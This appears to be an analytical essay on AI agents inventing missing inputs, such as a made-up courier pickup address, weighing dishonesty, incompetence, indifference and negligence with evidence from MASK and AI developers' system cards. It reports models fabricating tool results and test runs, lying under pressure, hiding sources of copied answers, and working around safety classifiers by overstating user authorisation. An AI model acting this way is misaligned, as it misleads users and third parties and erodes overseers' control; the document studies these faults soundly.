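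Simply forbidding an agent to invent values works only if the agent notices that a value is missing, and it gives the agent no next step. Specific guidance seems to work better. In *Beyond Function Calling*, hints aimed at the particular fault fixed many failed tasks, and extra computing time helped less. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's agents recovered more often when the error message identified the unsupported argument. Chethan's software rejects "BOND-1" and lists the valid identifiers, and the agent then resubmits the call with S4.

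In the courier case, a developer might write, "If the pickup address is not in the conversation or the user's contacts, ask for it before booking." Nobody seems to have used the same incomplete requests to compare an instruction like this with the general prohibition, although the experiment would take little effort.

### What does asking cost?

Every question takes the user's time, and an agent that asks too many is hardly worth using. A courier form might have a dozen optional fields, such as insurance and packaging, and answering a question about each would take the user longer than filling in the form. OpenAI counts "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a fault and tracks it alongside deceptive behaviour. The question-answering prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes a maximum number of questions and an instruction not to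 rephrase the user's own question and ask it back.

Asking users for less context can also make a model's responses worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model seeks much less context in health conversations than GPT-5.2 did. It is more precise when the user has already supplied enough, but worse at seeking context when something may be missing. Its overall scores, which combine this gain and loss, hardly changed, falling from 63.3% to 62.6% on the main health test and rising from 94.5% to 96.6% on another version.

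Tasks need different levels of caution because some mistakes do much more harm than others. OpenAI now lets developers of computer-use agents set their own policy for which actions need the user's confirmation, in addition to OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions. For example, a courier firm could require confirmation of the pickup address but let the agent choose the packaging.

Caution can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, but not necessarily when the problem is a missing input. The models that Xu and colleagues trained to ask questions completed more tasks than before, with fewer tool calls (the Llama model's average fell from 2.2 to 1.5). This is partly because the training ranked a correct call above a question, so it did not favor asking when the model already had what it needed.

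For a question to help, the user also has to give a useful answer. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have corrected it. When a language model played the operator, only 7% of such replies left out the fact. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how much a conversation with the user helps in practice.

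An agent can't rely on asking for clarification when nobody is available to answer. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a robot planner that asks for clarification before it acts. On ten ambiguous tasks, it reached the goal in eight when a user answered its questions and in one when it received only a fixed automatic reply. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the problem affects any agent that runs unattended, such as overnight.

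OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model meant to fill routine gaps from context and ask when the answer could change the outcome. While it waits, it can continue work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the behavior it describes is close to what the rule for asking would recommend.

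When nobody can reply, the agent has to compare the expected loss from guessing with the loss from leaving the task undone. Suppose that missing Friday's collection is a loss of 10 and a wrong guess is a loss of 40. If a guess is 90% likely to be right, its expected loss is 4, so the agent should book the courier and leave the user a note about what it assumed. If two offices are on file and the agent has no reason to prefer either, the expected loss is 20, so it should prepare the booking, leave the address blank and wait for the morning.

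## Is inventing an input a failure of honesty or of competence?

A user who discovers that the agent made up the address 22 Station Road may well say that it lied, while a developer reading the same log is more likely to call it a bug. An agent can be dishonest or incompetent without being both, and the diagnosis affects how it is trained. A developer who sees dishonesty will train the agent to admit its guesses, and one who sees incompetence will train it to notice missing inputs.

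### Does a booking state anything?

On the standard philosophical account, you lie when you state something you believe is false and intend your listener to believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this account to language models, counting a model as lying when its statement differs from what it believes and it intends the receiver to believe the statement. Whether the statement is true does not matter. Someone who believes the office is at 40 Mill Lane and tells you it is at 22 Station Road has lied, even if the firm moved to Station Road that morning.

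This account doesn't fit tool calls well, because a tool call is an instruction. "Collect a parcel from 22 Station Road at 10:00" is neither true nor false, so an agent that makes up the address has arguably stated nothing. But some forms require statements, such as a customs form that must list a parcel's contents and value. An agent that makes up those details has made a false declaration in the user's name.

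The courier's dispatcher also concludes from the form that the customer chose the address and the time. The agent never says so, but it has still misled the dispatcher.

When the agent reports back, "Booked for Friday" is true but omits that the agent invented the address, which the user needed to know. "I've booked a collection from your office" is false, because the driver is going somewhere else. "I used the address you gave me" is also false, and it is the most likely of the three to be a lie, because the conversation shows that the user gave no address.

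| What the agent does | Who relies on it | Is anything false stated? | What would make it dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters 22 Station Road | The courier's software | Usually not | The form asks for a declaration, and the agent knows it has no basis for one |
| Lets the form imply that the user chose the address | The dispatcher | No, but the form misleads | The agent knows that the user chose nothing |
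| Reports "Booked for Friday" | The user | No, but the report omits the guess | The agent knows that it guessed and keeps quiet so that the user won't object |

An agent that enters a guess and immediately tells the user it guessed has misled the dispatcher but not the user. A test that checks only the tool call gives this agent the same score as one that guesses without telling the user.

An invented input can cause harm even if language models are incapable of lying. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model can't lie because it never says anything, and this objection would dismiss the whole question of honesty or competence. But if an agent invented a delivery address, the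 courier's software would still send a driver to the wrong place.

### Dishonest, or just mistaken?

The case for calling an invented input dishonest starts with the fact that the agent has the whole conversation in front of it and can easily check whether the user gave an office address. A made-up address is almost certainly wrong, so an agent that registers that it is guessing has every reason to believe the office is somewhere else. By contrast, a model that is 60% sure of a founding year believes its answer is more likely right than wrong. If both stated their guesses as fact, "your office is at 22 Station Road" would be closer to a lie than "the company was founded in 1987".

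Some standards of honesty require more than not lying. When Anthropic scored Claude Mythos Preview against the document that sets out Claude's intended values, one question was whether the model is "truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative". A calibrated speaker does not present a guess as settled, so an unmarked guess is a lapse in honesty by this standard, even if the agent half believes it.

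All of this assumes that the agent noticed that the input was missing. A proofreader who overlooks a missing word isn't lying by passing the page. Intention is even harder to establish. An agent that reports "Booked for Friday" may be hiding that it guessed the day, or it may be writing the kind of short summary it was trained to write.

On the rival view, the agent simply failed to compare the form with the conversation. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have any belief about deceiving anyone, and it fits clinical confabulation, in which patients believe what they say. If it is right, more capable models should invent less, and Mythos Preview did much better than its predecessors when material was missing.

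But incompetence doesn't explain everything. Models guessed at Anthropic's login screens even though the missing input was obvious, and Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely separate from general skill. Anthropic also found that earlier Claude models, when they lacked a tool, often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result, as if a database had returned it. Mythos Preview consistently reported that the tool was missing and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run. Writing a convincing fake result takes some skill and knowledge of what databases return, though the model might still be wrong about whether it has access to one.

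Knowing when to stop is a competence, so one could defend the incompetence view by treating an invented input as a failure of that competence. But any fault, including lying, could then count as a lack of the skill to avoid it, which leaves the view with almost no content.

### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word "bullshit" a technical sense in a 1986 essay. Fisher (2024) sets out the account in four parts. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, don't care what their audience believes about it, intend the audience to think they are speaking sincerely, and are not lying. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether they do.

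Frankfurt thought bullshitters mislead people mainly about what they are up to. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that what the bullshitter "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". This describes the courier booking rather well. The user thinks the agent is carrying out an instruction, but it is completing a form, and it entered 22 Station Road just because that fits the box.

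Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in this sense, rather than a liar or a hallucinator. To keep their argument from depending on what a machine intends, they distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They treat indifference as the absence of an attitude, so a system with no attitudes would count as a soft bullshitter.

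Fisher broadly agrees with them but thinks this step is too quick. If indifference is a state of mind, a mindless system can't have it. Even if indifference is only an absence of concern, the system may not count as a speaker. Pebbles on a beach that happen to spell "hi", for example, have not greeted anyone. Fisher proposes looking at the process instead, so that a language model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed as true or false.

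Whether a system checks its answers depends on how its developers built it. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a cheerful story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond in front of photographers. A month later, given the same prompt, it replied that no such incident was documented. Fisher doesn't know what had changed, but the system seemed to have begun checking. Fisher's definition covers factual questions, but it extends easily enough to requests for action such as booking a courier, since filling in a box labelled "pickup address" amounts to answering a factual question.

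The main problem with the original charge is that it is too broad. If a language model is indifferent to truth whatever it writes, it is bullshitting when it copies 40 Mill Lane from the user's contacts as well as when it makes up 22 Station Road, so the word doesn't distinguish the booking that went wrong from one that went right. Routledge (2025) makes a related complaint in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* and asks for concepts aimed at specific faults instead of blanket moral judgements. Fisher's version avoids the problem of breadth because it depends on whether the system checked. One of the rival definitions Fisher lists, speaking without adequate evidence, also avoids it and is close to the grounding rule for tool calls.

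### Negligence

Suppose a human assistant had booked the courier and made up the address. The employer might wonder whether the assistant had forgotten to check, hadn't cared, or had hoped nobody would notice. None of these would excuse it, because an assistant who books a collection has a duty to find out where the parcel is, and inventing an address breaches that duty.

In a 1947 judgment, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The rule for when an agent should ask has the same form. By that rule, booking with an invented address is negligent, while using an office that is 99% likely to be the right one is reasonable care.

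The developer and the business that runs the agent can owe the user a duty, even if software can't because it can't be sued or feel shame. They decided that the form should have no "not provided" option and that training should reward completed bookings. Placing the fault with them also has the advantage that they can change those decisions.

A more serious weakness is that negligence understates the worst case, in which an agent knows it made up the address and hides the fact. Calling an agent negligent also doesn't help much with fixing it, since an agent that overlooks gaps and one that conceals them may be equally negligent but need different training. Negligence is the best of the four ideas for deciding that a booking was wrong, because the log is enough to settle it, while the other three are attempts to explain why the error happened.

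### How laboratories and benchmarks classify it

Anthropic tests for input hallucinations under the heading of honesty, and writes that when context is missing, "an honest model should ask for and acknowledge" the gap. But it describes the problem as a model misunderstanding its own context, which is a matter of competence.

Anthropic lists input hallucination among eight "dishonesty-related metrics" for Claude Mythos 5.1, along with "user deception", which it defines as unprompted intentional deception. Listing them separately implies that a model can hallucinate an input without intending to deceive. Two other metrics cover omissions, one for leaving out important facts and one for failing to disclose bad or lazy work. These are the closest to the case of the report that says only "Booked for Friday". Mythos 5.1's scores on both were broadly similar to those of other recent models, so there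 was no sign that its better handling of inputs came with a much greater willingness to disclose what it left out.

OpenAI's missing-image test counts a confident answer about an absent picture as deception. Most research on tool use does not assess whether errors are deceptive. *Beyond Function Calling* scores completed tasks, and Ye and colleagues counted invented values together with every other kind of wrong call. The same made-up address could therefore be counted as dishonesty by one laboratory, as deception by another, and as a wrong argument in a benchmark. A fall in one of these rates is little evidence of a fall in the others.

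### MASK and the limits of a lie detector

The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is the most developed attempt to measure lying separately from error. Ren and colleagues built it from 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The model first receives a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to say something false, for instance while drafting a press statement. The researchers then ask it neutrally about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check whether the model's belief is consistent.

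A second model reduces each reply to a definite value, and ordinary software compares the values. The model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its neutral answer, and it is inaccurate if its neutral answer differs from the truth. A model that believed the rate was 15% and said so would be honest but inaccurate. On a sample of 150 examples, the automatic verdicts on lying agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

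Ren and colleagues found in early 2025 that ten prominent models lied at rates from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Knowing more evidently doesn't make a model more truthful under pressure. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched their verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

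The honesty score is 100% minus the rate of lying, so a model also gains points when it evades the question or has no settled belief. No model in the published comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4 points must have come from something other than telling the truth. The benchmark also leaves out lies of omission and doesn't test for an intent to mislead, which is assumed from the way the examples are written.

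These choices affect how MASK would score the courier example. A model asked neutrally where the user's office is should say that it doesn't know. MASK would then record "no belief", and nothing the agent later wrote about Station Road could count as a lie. To catch a lie, a tester would have to change the proposition from "the office is at 22 Station Road" to "the user has told me where the office is". An agent that answers no to the second proposition and then writes "I used the address you gave me" has contradicted itself about something it could check by reading the conversation.

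Two of the benchmark's six categories come close to such a test. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), "fabricated statistics" tests whether a model invents or manipulates numbers. "Situation-provided facts" gives the model private information and encourages it to tell the user something else. The second category needs no neutral questions, because the facts are already in the conversation. A courier test would combine the two, with an invented value and a conversation showing that nobody supplied it.

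Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives the model. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt steered it toward such claims. It recognised in its written reasoning that the claims were false, but made them anyway, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

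This meets the belief condition about as clearly as any evidence could. Whether it amounts to lying depends on the audience, since a moon-landing hoax written on request may be closer to advertising copy than to deceit. Either way, the model that did this hallucinated inputs less than its predecessors. If models invented inputs mainly because they were willing to say what they believed was false, the two behaviors should have increased or decreased together.

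Earlier Claude models show a similar mismatch. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had identical MASK rates, which *Honesty & Hallucinations* reads from Anthropic's chart as 95.4%, but Haiku 4.5 did far better than Opus 4.5 when a tool was missing. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest MASK rate of the five models compared, at 89.1%, but before Mythos Preview it was the best at admitting that context was missing. Even allowing for how Anthropic selected the missing-tool prompts, a good MASK score does not guarantee that a model won't invent inputs. MASK also gives the model a reason to say something false, whereas the courier agent is under no such pressure to make up an address.

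### Evidence that could decide a case

To help tell the explanations apart, researchers can check whether the agent says the address is unknown when asked separately, whether its internal activity marks the address as made up, and whether it tells the user that it guessed. They can also test whether rewarding the agent for admitting that information is missing makes it invent less.

| If the cause is | Says "unknown" when asked | Internal states mark the value as made up | Discloses the guess | Invents less when admitting a gap pays |
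|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incompetence | Often not | No | No, as it has noticed nothing | Hardly |
| Indifference | Yes | No, as it never checked | Seldom | Yes |
| Negligence | Either | Either | Meets the duty if done in time | Either |

Negligence allows almost any pattern because it concerns what the agent should have done.

The easiest way to test whether an agent knew an input was missing is to ask it. A researcher could stop a copy of the conversation just before the booking and ask, "Has the user said where the office is?" Anthropic already does something similar with made-up concepts, and calls a model dishonest "for the purposes of this evaluation" if it rejects a concept when asked directly but goes along with it when the user assumes it exists. However, a direct question may prompt the agent to check something it would otherwise have overlooked,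 so a "no" shows only that the agent could have known, which establishes negligence but not a lie. Asking afterwards is less reliable because the agent may also invent its explanation, as the agent that ordered 72 eggs did when it blamed a line that wasn't on the shopping list.

The best evidence about internal states comes from the method that puts a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic gave this method to a Claude-based investigator, which searched transcripts for places where the internal activity differed from or went beyond what the model had written. The clearest case is the game-strategy session, in which the model reported winning test runs although it had no way to run code. The read-outs at the words reporting those runs included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

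If the read-outs are right, the model stated that it had run tests while representing that it hadn't. That meets one condition for a lie, believing that the statement is false, but it doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive. It is also evidence against pure indifference to the truth, because a system that never considered whether its claim was true would have no reason to represent the claim as fabricated.

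The evidence is narrow, however, because it comes from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 and from sessions already flagged as concerning. The read-outs are generated text and may be inaccurate. Even an accurate one might reflect how any informed reader would see the passage, without having influenced the decision to write it. The case also differs from the courier agent's, because the model invented a result after the work was supposedly done, while the courier agent invents an argument in order to do the work. Anthropic did not regard these patterns as signs of significant misalignment.

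The same search also found sessions that fit the other explanations. In some, the model internally represented an approval that the user had never given, and these look like honest mistakes. In others, it represented a caveat as important but left it out of its reply, as in the silent "Booked for Friday", which is harder to excuse. The same model can therefore make the same outward error in different ways, so a judgment about one booking may not apply to the next.

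Some detectors can spot ungrounded arguments from an agent's internal activity, but their success is weaker evidence of what the agent knows. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's external judge, which read only the text, did nearly as well on one agent. A model can also contain information that it doesn't use.

Anthropic has tested whether models disclose where their answers came from, though with found answers instead of invented ones. The model received coding tasks whose solutions were available in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. The test measured whether the final message disclosed the source of a copied solution, and did not treat the copying itself as a fault. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time, a lower rate than Opus 5's and a higher one than Mythos 5's, though the difference from Mythos 5 was not statistically significant. Since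 models so often don't disclose where correct values came from, an agent's silence about a made-up address is poor evidence that it is hiding something.

A model can mislead third parties through explicit claims as well as silence. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Those overstatements misled a permission system, much as the booking form misleads the dispatcher. Anthropic judged that the model worked around these controls to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

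It helps to score an agent's action separately from its report of that action. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic plotted how recklessly the model used its tools against how deceptively it behaved, which separated destructive actions the model fully disclosed from those it hid. The final version had no cases of hidden destructive actions. A tester could do the same for invented inputs, giving one mark for the tool call and another for what the agent tells the user.

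Incentives change behaviour. GPT-5.2 answered far more questions about missing images when its instructions demanded a bare integer, though the images were missing in both cases. Ren and colleagues found that adding a plain request to be honest raised the MASK scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Inability alone would not explain these changes. But carelessness can also respond to incentives, as when a clerk takes more care because mistakes are deducted from their wages. The results therefore rule out the simplest form of incompetence without establishing dishonesty.

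### The same tests on a wrong founding year

A model that gives 1987 as the courier company's founding year is certainly asserting something, whereas a model that makes a booking may not be. Whether it is lying depends on what it believes. If it answers 1987 every time anyone asks, its statement matches its belief, and MASK would count it as honest and inaccurate. If it gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, it has no settled belief and again hasn't lied. It would be lying if it answered 1994 to a neutral question and then wrote 1987 in a brochure for a client who wanted to look well established.

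The internal evidence points mostly towards a failure of self-knowledge. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a familiar name can switch off the signal for declining to answer even when the model never learned the fact in question. The model can then give a year without anything in that process marking it as false. Indifference to the truth better explains a model that gives a new answer each time than one that always says 1987, which may have learned the wrong date.

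Incentives also matter in factual hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment with stated penalties showed. Uncertainty is easier to disclose in prose than in a booking form, because a model can write "probably 1987" in a sentence and every reader will see the "probably".

The standard of care for negligence also differs between the two cases. A model answering from memory cannot reread its training data, so we can only expect it to look the year up if it has a search tool, or otherwise to say how sure it is. The courier agent has less excuse because it can read the conversation and usually ask the user.
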